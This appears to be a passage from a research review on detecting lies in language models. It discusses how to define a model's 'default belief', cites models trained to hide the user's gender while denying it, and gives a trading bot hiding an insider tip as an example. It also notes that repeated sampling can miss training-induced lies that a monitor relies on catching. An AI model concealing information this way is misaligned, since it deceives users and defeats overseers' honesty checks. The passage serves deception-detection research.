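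Von Klinski and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by defining a default belief as what the assistant consistently asserts when it has no incentive to lie. To establish it, they sample five answers to each question under the assistant prompt. They can label any later answer as honest or a lie by comparing it with those five, without first interpreting the model's activations.

The definition chooses the assistant as the character whose view counts. This choice is reasonable for a monitor, because users normally rely on the assistant's word. The philosophical objection remains that a question to the assistant is still asked within a context. Levinstein and Herrmann say that no prompt can get outside the "language game" to reach what the model really thinks.

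Consistent answers are also weaker evidence of belief than they seem. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, five matching answers suggest that the assistant isn't making things up, but a character who always tells the same lie would also give matching answers. The condition about incentives should exclude such cases, yet training can create an incentive that no prompt reveals. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide the user's gender. Someone who sampled these models repeatedly would record the denial as their default belief, although their written reasoning contradicts it.

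As one condition for attributing a belief, *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a narrower comparison, between the model's answer under some pressure and its answer after the smallest change that removes the pressure. For a trading bot that hides an insider tip, that change could keep the role but remove the reason to hide the tip. A model playing a flat-earther would presumably still say that the Earth is flat, so the comparison gives no reason to call the answer a lie, even though the answer contradicts the assistant's default belief. The comparison therefore detects only statements that the character itself has a reason to falsify.

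A model's default belief may also change during a conversation. Marks and colleagues report that some exchanges, including emotional ones, can move a model's activations away from the region associated with the Assistant. Five answers collected at the start would still be a usable label, but they might no longer match what the model would assert if a user asked it directly after such a shift.

Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so their data can't separate default belief from actual truth. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong could separate them, because a probe of default belief should score the assistant's mistake as true and a probe of actual truth should score it as false. The probe of actual truth can do so only if the model's activations contain the correct answer.
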